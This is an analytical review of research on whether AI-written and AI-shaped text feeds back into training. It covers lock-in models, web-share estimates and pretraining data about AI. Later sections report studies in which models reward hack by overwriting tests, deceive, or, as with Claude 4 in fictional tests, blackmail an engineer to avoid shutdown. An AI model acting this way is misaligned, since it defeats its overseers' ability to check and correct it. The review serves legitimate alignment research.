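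The experiment gives some reason to doubt that avoiding a model's style makes human writing more varied. But every group had the same goal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of avoiding AI style from the effect of five rounds of editing. GPT-5.2's articles may also have started with an unusually rich vocabulary, in which case some of the loss would have been a return to normal.

### The lock-in hypothesis

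People may adjust their opinions as well as their words. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with more confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from new data. They argue that a population could eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

In one formal model, an AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements of it. In every round, the AI combines the people's current estimates, and each person combines the AI's estimate with their own measurements. The people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the resulting estimates.

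Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group locks in a false estimate if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

To see why, suppose the AI becomes more confident by one unit. Each person's confidence then rises by $\lambda_2$, and the AI gets $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ back from each of the $N-1$ people. If the total is less than one unit, the feedback dies away and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than one, the feedback grows exponentially. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they can't correct the errors in the early ones. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the total is exactly 1. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, so the feedback grows by 21 percent each round.

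This threshold looks very easy to cross with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's trust in each user may shrink as the number of users grows. If an AI with 100 million users gave each one a weight of one in 100 million, lock-in would require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Fact-checking, and anything a model learns independently of its users, would also work against lock-in.

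The team next simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all played by the model GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on a contested question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model, acting as an authority, read all the opinions and sent back a summary, and the agents then updated their views. On each of four questions, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The team did not retrain any model, and it told the agents how far to trust the authority. The result may therefore reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano follows such instructions more than how people change their minds.

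Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a dataset of conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, where two concepts on the same small branch count as similar. If new models reinforce what people already think, the diversity of these concepts should start to fall faster when the site switches to a new version of GPT, so they looked for sudden changes in the trend's slope on those dates.

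On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test. Other measures gave less consistent results, especially for the last version of GPT-3.5. Overall, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

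The bends have other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users, which would explain why the evidence is weaker when the analysis follows individuals. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or something else may have happened around the same dates. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

Even a drop caused by the new version of GPT would not establish the whole loop. The new version might give more uniform answers because of post-training changes unrelated to users' earlier messages, and those answers could then make users' messages more uniform. The WildChat results are therefore better evidence that a model can influence its users than that this influence reaches later models through training.

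### Guides and instruction files

These adjustments can reach a later model only if people put them in text that developers collect. Prompting advice circulates online, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the popularity of phrases such as "8K" to online communities that recommended them for better pictures. The most systematic evidence concerns coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with some independence. Programmers guide them with instruction files, which are often published alongside the code.

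Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for the two main kinds of instruction file, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. He found at least one in 26.3 percent of the projects, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. Half of the projects with such files had more than about 800 words of instructions. An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (2025), collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects, but it covered only projects that already used coding agents.

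Much of this text tells the agent things a new human colleague would also need to know, such as how to build the software and run its tests, so it is not an adjustment to a model's habits. Other rules look more like responses to something an agent did. About half of the projects with instructions tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Among the files with rules about writing tests, 4.9 percent forbid weakening a test to make it pass. Only about one project in ten cites an incident or other evidence for any of its instructions, so it is usually impossible to tell whether whoever wrote a rule had seen the problem or copied the rule from somewhere else.

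The files also mix text by people with text by machines. Zarzycki found signs of a generator, an automatic insertion, shared text or an AI-assisted first version in a third of the instruction sets. People or their agents later edited most of them. The web framework Next.js inserts its own warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. A developer who wanted to keep only the human text would find it hard to separate from the rest.

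It is unclear whether training on these files would narrow a later model. The projects share broad concerns more than exact rules, and only 1 percent of the instruction sets are near-copies of another owner's file. From repeated demands to verify work, a later agent might learn to verify its work, but it might also learn that agents usually fail to do so. The second possibility depends on how descriptions of AI affect models.

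None of the work cited here measures how instruction files, prompting guides or tutorials affect later models trained on them. It may be too early to measure this for instruction files, because Zarzycki's record of when projects adopted them begins in January 2025, and the web pages used for Olmo 3 stop in December 2024.

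## How much of this text reaches training corpora

The third premise of the loop is that text written by models, and by people who have adjusted to them, enters the training corpora of later models. How much enters depends on how much of it is on the web, which pages a developer's filters keep, and how often those pages are repeated in the training mix.

### Estimates for the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and found that about 24 percent of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

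Other recent estimates run from 10 to 35 percent. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, covers English-language pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published pages, and *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites.

| Study | Sample | Detector | What counts | Share |
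|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, Common Crawl, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, Common Crawl, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | Pages scoring at least 0.2, where 0 is fully human and 1 fully AI | 10% in July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
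| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages at their first capture by the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | Pages whose longest paragraph is AI-written or AI-assisted | About 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites with English prose, Common Crawl, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars | Sites where most of the text is AI-written | 20.9% in January to July 2026 |

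A Chinese-language news item, Sina's *AI正在撕裂互联网，AI现在只能吃垃圾食品* (2026), credited Northwestern University with finding that AI had generated one in six of the sites that AI crawlers collect. This almost certainly refers to *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), which studied the sources that AI search tools cite. The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these tools, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and found that about 16 percent of the cited sources were AI-generated. A search tool picks its sources to answer a particular question, so this figure does not measure how much of a web crawl or training corpus is AI-generated.

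### "Some AI text" and "mostly AI text"

The project manager's planning guide, which combines the manager's advice with a dozen of the assistant's answers, could count as AI text in one study and human text in another. Visokay and colleagues would count it as AI text if their detectors flagged the assistant's answers. Dolezal and colleagues would do so if the assistant wrote the longest paragraph. In the study by He and Govindan, the manager's site would count only if the assistant had written most of it.

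Defining AI-written text more narrowly can halve an estimate. Root Nation's *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?* reports that in the study by Dolezal and colleagues, AI fully generated about 17 percent of new sites, while the 35 percent figure includes sites with any AI assistance.

Detectors also differ in how often they flag text of mixed authorship. Visokay and colleagues tested theirs on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which typically produced about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of them and Binoculars only 34 percent. This is partly why He and Govindan used Binoculars, as they did not want to count human text that a model had polished. When they had models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites, their method labelled no more than three as mostly AI-written.

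Which definition is better depends on the habit in question. A page polished by AI can carry a model's vocabulary and sentence patterns, but a person still chose its topic and what to say. If the concern is that models all produce the same few ideas, the "mostly AI" figures are more relevant. No definition will cleanly separate human from AI writing, though. In Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, described the two as "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy."

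Counting sites gives a different result from counting pages, because a site count gives a dog-walking service with 15 pages the same weight as a national newspaper. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-connected tier of the web, which consists largely of small businesses, local groups and personal sites. The share was 11.6 percent in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

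### An unexplained gap

Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8 percent of English-only pages, while Bestvater and colleagues found it on 10 percent of English pages. Differences in definition don't easily explain the gap. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and their latest snapshots were about a month apart.

One difference is that the Pew team did not correct for detector errors. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and it caught about 72 percent of AI-written English text in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests. If both rates held for Pew's 2026 sample, the corrected share would be

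$$\frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.72 - 0.01} \approx 0.13$$

This closes only a small part of the gap. The teams also prepared their pages differently. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other boilerplate before running the detector. The Pew Research Center used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which often still contains menus and footers that could make AI writing harder to detect. Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector also flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests that they set a looser threshold. They subtracted the expected false alarms, but this correction assumes that error rates on new pages are similar to those measured on old pages and test collections.

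The higher figure also calls for caution because it rests mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues meant Binoculars to be an independent check, but by their own estimate it did about as well as chance on web pages. Binoculars worked much better for He and Govindan, who combined its scores for 15 pages per site, but they tested this on sites they had generated themselves. For English pages in mid-2026, anything from about 10 to 33 percent seems possible.

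### How older pages dilute the share

The Pew Research Center's two figures, 10 and 35 percent, differ mostly because of the pages' ages. A snapshot of the web contains many pages written before ChatGPT existed. If none of those older pages contained AI text, and if the pages with known dates were typical, newer pages would make up about 29 percent of the snapshot, since 10 is 29 percent of 35. But Pew could find publication dates for only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and it warns that these are not a random subset.

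The same pattern appears in an earlier study of websites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classed 4.3 percent of a random sample of Common Crawl sites from 2020 to 2025 as mostly AI-written. The share was 7.25 percent among sites that Common Crawl first visited after ChatGPT's release, and 10.08 percent among those it first visited in 2024 or 2025.

A training corpus dilutes AI text in the same way. As an illustration with invented inputs, suppose that 40 percent of a corpus dates from after ChatGPT's release and that 35 percent of that part is AI-written. The AI share of the whole is then

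$$0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.14$$

or 14 percent. If the 35 percent included pages that a model had only edited, the share of actual words by models would be lower.

Because older pages dilute the AI share of all pages, that share can keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off. It rises as long as new pages contain a higher proportion of AI text than the existing stock. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the company Graphite, which found a roughly stable AI share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026.

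Olmo 3 illustrates how far a training corpus can lag behind the web. It draws on 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates suggest that about 11 percent of web pages contained AI text by then. Common Crawl published only 36 snapshots between ChatGPT's release and August 2026, so fewer than 36 of Olmo 3's can date from after the release. Even if 36 did, and 11 percent of the pages in each contained AI text, the share across all 104 would be below 4 percent, assuming snapshots of equal size. Filtering could then change this share considerably.

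### From the crawl to the training mix

Crawling probably raises the share of AI text in a corpus. Common Crawl can't collect pages behind a paywall or login, and Axios notes that people presumably wrote most paywalled content. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely to block AI crawlers than sites with misinformation are. The estimates above that use Common Crawl already include this effect, but they would overstate the AI share of the web as a whole.

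Filtering by language can raise the share further. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 32.8 percent of English-only pages and 17.0 percent of pages with no English. Based on Visokay and colleagues' figures, keeping only the English-only pages would raise a corpus's AI share from 24 to 33 percent, and keeping bilingual pages as well would raise it to about 28 percent. The effect would have been smaller for a corpus that ended in January 2025, when the two groups were only 6.5 percentage points apart. The non-English figure is less certain because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of the AI text in the non-English test collection.

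To filter out low-quality text, He and Govindan next applied the rules from Dolma, an earlier open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. These rules drop lines that do not end in punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words, or too many lines that start with bullet points. Of the recent English pages that were long enough to test, 85 percent passed. The researchers then discarded pages that shared more than half their text with other pages on the same site, which left 76 percent of those that had passed. After all these steps, more than a fifth of the sites from 2026 were still mostly AI-written.

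So filters of this kind let a lot of AI text through. But He and Govindan ran the detector only on pages that had passed, so their results can't show whether AI-written pages pass more often than human ones. Pages from 2014 passed the Dolma rules slightly less often than recent pages, at 79 percent, but the web has changed in many other ways since then. Assistants' prose seems likely to do well under the rules because it is usually well punctuated and full of common words. Guides fare less well. The manager's guide could fail altogether if it consisted mostly of bullet points. If it passed, the rules might still remove any sample prompts that lacked a full stop or question mark, while keeping the assistant's paragraphs.

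Removing duplicates probably raises the share of AI text too. A news agency report that a hundred sites copy word for word can shrink to one copy, while a hundred articles that a model wrote in response to the same request may share no long passages and all survive. Older pages may also lose more copies, since an old page may appear in dozens of snapshots and a page from 2024 in only a few. Deduplication removed three quarters of Olmo 3's documents, and if most of the deleted copies were of older pages, the AI share rose.

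The quality classifier could raise or lower the share of AI text. Olmo 3's was trained partly on chatbot conversations, so it may give higher scores to pages that sound like an assistant. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 6 percent of pages at .gov and .edu addresses, compared with 29.5 percent at .com addresses, so a classifier that favoured official and academic sources would reduce the AI share.

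Weighting then multiplies whatever preference the classifier has, because high-scoring pages can appear several times in the mix. Suppose AI text makes up a share $a$ of the collected pages, and that filtering and weighting together leave $r$ copies of the average AI-written page for every copy of the average human one. Its share of the final mix is

$$a' = \frac{ra}{ra + (1-a)}$$

If the share of AI text starts at the illustrative 14 percent from above, an $r$ of 2 would raise it to 25 percent, and an $r$ of one half would lower it to 7.5 percent. A pipeline's overall effect may therefore matter as much as the amount of AI text on the web. A developer could measure $r$ by running a detector on the same sample of pages before and after each step, although detector errors would limit the precision.

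### Accidental and deliberate intake

All of this concerns AI text that developers collect by accident. They also add synthetic data on purpose, in amounts that can be much larger. The pretraining data for the largest K2-Horizon model included roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. If 14 percent of the data were accidental AI text, that would be 2.1 trillion tokens.

The balance was probably different for Olmo 3. If 4 percent of its Common Crawl text was AI-written, the model would have been trained by accident on about 180 billion tokens of AI text, more than its whole midtraining stage used. That text would have been scattered through the longest stage of training, whereas the synthetic data its developers chose was concentrated near the end.

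Developers have more control over deliberate data. They know which model wrote it and what they asked for, so they can check it for repetition, as the K2 team did when it removed "Good luck!" from its programming tasks. They usually know neither the model nor the prompt behind accidental text. Habits in deliberate data are therefore easier to trace, even though a single model can supply far more of that data.

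AI text that enters corpora by accident also reflects what people choose to publish. He and Govindan found that mostly AI-written sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services and less likely to be personal. Dolezal and colleagues found that pages with AI text were more alike than human ones (mean cosine similarity 0.070 versus 0.053) and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Some of this may come from the narrow range of the models' writing, but shops' product descriptions would be similar and positive even if people wrote them. A corpus full of such pages may also contain few exchanges in which someone asks an assistant for an estimate.

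Dolezal and colleagues expect accidental text to affect pretraining much more than post-training, because developers mostly generate new data for the later stages.

### What the estimates leave out

None of these studies counts human-written text that reflects people's adjustments to AI, because their detectors look for a model's style. They would probably classify the manager's own advice as human, along with a tutorial that recommends prompts its author found by trial and error.

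The share of text that reflects the behaviour of earlier models could therefore be higher than these estimates. If 24 percent of pages contain AI text, the other 76 percent include pages that AI has not influenced and pages by people who have adjusted to AI by changing what they ask for or how they write. Correcting the estimates for adjusted text would require knowing roughly how common it is. The counts of instruction files on GitHub cover only one kind, on a site where many of the readers are coding agents.

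The studies also do not cover some of this text. Visokay and colleagues left out short pages, which excludes most individual posts and comments, and Common Crawl misses much of social media. People often swap prompting tips in such places, and a developer with its own licence for a forum's archive could still train on those tips.

Measuring adjusted human text directly would mean estimating what people would have written if the models had behaved differently. Yakura and colleagues did this for single words such as "delve". The same estimate would be much harder to make for requests that people have stopped making, which may never have been common in public text.

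## Whether descriptions of AI change how models behave

Prompting guides and instruction files often imply something about how AI assistants behave. The fourth premise of the loop is that training on such text changes how later models behave, even after post-training. Most research on this concerns misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want. Several teams have trained models on text that describes AI systems as deceptive or trustworthy, then checked whether the models came to resemble the description, but none of them measured narrowing.

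### How a statement becomes a disposition

Suppose a model reads many times during pretraining that AI assistants hide their mistakes. At first it learns this only as a fact about a kind of character, just as it learns that butlers are discreet. The fact begins to affect the model's own behaviour once a developer sets the model up as an AI assistant, because the model then predicts what such a character would do. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, since the statement that shapes the answer appears in the training data but not in the prompt. The model that answered in German after reading about Pangolin was a simple case.

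A simplified version of the persona account by Marks and colleagues shows how this could affect the project manager's assistant. Suppose a base model has two kinds of assistant in mind. When someone asks for a single estimate, the willing kind gives one 80 percent of the time and the reluctant kind 10 percent of the time. The chance that the model gives an estimate is then

$$P(\text{estimate}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{estimate} \mid c)$$

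where $c$ is the kind of assistant. If the model considers both kinds equally likely, the chance is 45 percent. If guides like the manager's raise the probability of the reluctant kind to 80 percent, the chance falls to 24 percent.

Post-training then adds evidence about which assistant the model should play. The willing kind is eight times as likely as the other to give an estimate, so by Bayes' rule, one sample answer containing an estimate would change the odds from 4 to 1 against the willing kind to 2 to 1 in its favour. The chance that the model gives an estimate would rise to 57 percent. Real models don't update this neatly, but the example shows how a few relevant examples in post-training can outweigh a lot of pretraining text. If post-training has no relevant examples, the pretraining text determines the behaviour. Much of the disagreement below is about which of these situations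 is more common.

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher posting as TurnTrout (2025), proposed the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that a model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner urged AI companies to test changes to their training data, but he did not want people to stop writing about the danger. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

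### Pretraining on good and bad accounts of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It studies the "alignment prior", its term for the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model predicts when asked to act as a given character. It compares models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion more.

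The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. A second model was trained on web text from which a keyword filter had removed documents about AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of all tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed them behaving well. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, film summaries and other familiar forms.

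To test the models, the team used 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offer two options. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind on similar situations. It generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so the team could use these to check whether an effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

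The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured. The post-trained models had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless. "At the end" means the documents made up half of an extra billion tokens after midtraining.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
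|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Negative documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Positive documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

On the article questions, the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45 percent to 9 with positive documents and rose to 51 with negative ones. Only the improvement carried over to the held-out questions, where the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 with positive documents and stayed at 40 with negative ones. Random guessing would give a rate of 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that negative documents make a model choose badly. The rates of 68 and 74 percent for models trained on negative documents at the end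 of training are much stronger evidence, because they are well above chance.

The filtered model is the most relevant to the feedback loop because it is the only one that tests the effect of text already on the web. Removing that text lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, and from 40 to 22 percent on the held-out questions. The comparison is imperfect because the team replaced the flagged text, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, with repeats of other documents, and because the baseline model was the most inclined to choose an option for its position in the list. The team asked every question in both orders, so this habit pulls a score towards 50 percent. But if position alone decided a fifth of the answers, a rate of 31 percent would rise only to about 35, so the habit probably explains a small part of the difference.

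Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, modelled on Olmo 3's. On the article questions, the baseline's gap with the model given positive documents throughout shrank from 36 points to 24, and its gap with the filtered model shrank from 14 points to 6. Different safety examples might have shrunk the gaps further, because the team's examples mostly covered refusing dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

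One result goes against the hypothesis. After post-training, the model trained on negative documents throughout chose the misaligned option 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many descriptions of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which makes it easier for post-training to target. This explanation is incomplete, because models trained on the negative documents late stayed worse than the baseline. It also doesn't explain why the first model began improving early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on negative documents at the same rate. The team found no obvious mistake in its set-up that would explain this.

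The study trained only one model per condition, so some of the odd results may be due to chance. Its error margins cover variation between different wordings of the questions, but not between repeated training runs.

The type of document also mattered. The team added rewritten classic novels to midtraining, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The novels contained about 881 million tokens but had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions, which were dense and described situations much like those in the test. Much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and a small model may also struggle to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about its successor. The choice of training data made little difference to results on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as openness and extraversion.

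### OpenAI's test on a larger model

A follow-up from March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 positive documents (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of negative documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and similar areas. OpenAI left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

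On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, with the model trained on positive documents doing best and the one trained on negative documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose well much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

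This ranking did not hold on more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven evaluations in which the model responds to a chat message or a written scenario, including real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The models trained on positive and negative documents scored similarly on five of them. The positive-document model did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the negative-document model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither set. In tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems it can only pass by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly among the three models.

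OpenAI's best guess is that documents of either kind make misbehaviour more salient to the models, so they learn good behaviour faster in later training. This resembles the explanation Tice and colleagues gave for their odd result. The documents may also have taught the models to recognise when they were being tested, in which case better scores would not mean better behaviour. OpenAI did not measure this.

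The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they found effects in the same direction on the test they shared. They also used fairly similar amounts of text. In the original study, the models that read synthetic documents late in training saw about 500 million tokens of them, and large differences remained after post-training. But an o4-mini-sized model has presumably read far more ordinary text, so the same number of documents may have less effect.

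Two other differences seem more important. OpenAI followed the documents with reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not use, and reports that further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents on the realistic tests. OpenAI also tested behaviour that the documents did not closely resemble. Tice and colleagues' models were too small for the agent tests, so their result might have weakened there too.

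A third team's results suggest as much. In *Social Priors*, a study mostly about descriptions of users, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) also trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on negative documents from the original study. Another model rated the trained model's answers to open-ended questions for alignment from 0 to 100, and the average barely changed, from 84 to 85. However, the documents did affect its behaviour in a simulation where five agents share a fishing lake. Groups made up entirely of the trained model exhausted the fish in all 15 runs, while groups of the original Qwen model never did.

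### The case that post-training dominates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* in response to critics who say that publishing stories about hostile AI could help create it. The group argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group cites Claude 4, then a current model, which behaved much more like the assistant Anthropic had trained than like the Terminator. Claude 4 also seemed to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which is uncommon in internet text. Its unintended behaviours, such as flattering users, usually came from something post-training had rewarded.

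The group expected pretraining to matter even less as companies spent more of their computing power on reasoning training. It says it knows of no formal argument that a training stage's share of computing power matches its share of influence over a model's values. But OpenAI's later results fit the prediction, at least for the behaviour OpenAI tested.

The group's evidence comes from a preliminary Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by replacing the tests that check a program. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one about a Claude that often does this and one about a Claude that never does. Both sets discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it. The largest model's rate of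 reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. For a model from Anthropic's small Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent with the first set and fell to 2.9 percent with the second. Two other models each showed no response to one of the sets.

Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through several realistic forms of post-training, each on its own. Each brought attempts to overwrite a program's tests back to about zero, and all but one removed the rise in deception. Rates of ordinary reward hacking remained slightly higher, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers expect that a full pipeline, with several of these steps in sequence, would remove more.

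The AI Futures Project concludes that descriptions of AI become self-fulfilling only if the documents containing them are very prominent and little later training counteracts them. Hu and colleagues concentrated their documents in a separate stage after pretraining, whereas a story on the web is "a drop in the ocean" of pretraining text.

Tice and colleagues answer part of this objection. They spread their documents through pretraining and still found a large effect after post-training. But those documents made up 1 percent of the data and all agreed with one another, and ordinary writing about AI is unlikely to be that common or consistent. When the team spread negative documents in the same way, the post-trained model behaved better than the baseline, so the clearest evidence against the objection concerns good behaviour. The tiny share of training data that any one text makes up is a strong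 reason not to worry about a single story, but a weaker reason to dismiss the feedback loop, which would need many similar guides anyway.

Post-training may also hide a tendency without removing it. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little focus on reward after ordinary fine-tuning and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of the models learned to do it, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude ended up reasoning about reward much more often. The documents had apparently affected what the models would learn next, even though their behaviour had looked normal. A habit that post-training appears to have corrected could return in the same way if a later stage of training rewarded it.

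A reader's comment below the AI Futures post accepts that one essay makes little difference, but objects that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when a situation is sufficiently unlike anything in post-training. The commenter suspects that this is why some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, as a flatterer in a novel might. That example is speculative, and the group's own explanation, that raters reward flattery, is at least as plausible.

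### Anthropic's explanation for Claude 4

Anthropic later gave the same kind of explanation for one of its own failures. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude followed what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They now believe the gap was largely responsible.

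Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without the tools that an agent uses to send emails or edit files. When the researchers added tool descriptions to some of these chats, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI character was called Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved often. This suggests that safety training had taught the model to associate good behaviour partly with the character of Claude, and that the model drew on other expectations when playing a different AI.

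Text that changed those expectations helped. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. The poor results from *Huckleberry Finn* may differ because Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, and because their later stories also give the character's reasons for acting. They are not sure which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

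These experiments don't establish where the bad behaviour came from. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company publicly attributed it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post is more careful, saying that the model most likely learned such expectations from science fiction. Nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction, and good stories could improve a model whatever had made it misbehave. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence on the cause, though it used much smaller models.

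These improvements survived reinforcement learning, which is the opposite of what OpenAI generally found. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's reasoning training had no such aim. Anthropic's documents also described Claude's character by name and at length, whereas OpenAI used scenarios about various fictional AIs. Both companies found that positive documents helped on blackmail tests, the only type of test they both ran.

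### What models learn about their users

The manager's guide describes people as well as assistants, because it shows users who ask for scenarios. Kumar and colleagues tested whether descriptions of users can affect a model too. They took 1,625 scenarios from public reports on how people use AI, such as a researcher using it to survey a field, and had a model write documents based on them, each in four matched versions. The versions give users different main motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done. In the exploitative version, the researcher omits contrary evidence from the survey to mislead funders. Each version formed a collection of 12,358 training documents, and the team trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each collection.

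The copies' judgments of users reflected the text they were trained on. Those trained on text about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78 percent of harmless requests, while none of the others did so for more than 2 percent. The suspicious copies were also less willing to help with harmless requests but more willing to help with malicious ones.

The team then had the models play a trust game in which the model starts with \$10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player can return some of it. With no information about the other player, models trained on helpful users sent more to people than models trained on exploitative users. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the first group still sent an average of \$4.30 and the second sent \$0.08. When a random device with the same record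 decided how much to return, the second group sent \$7.19. So the second group mostly distrusted people, and the documents had not simply made it stingy.

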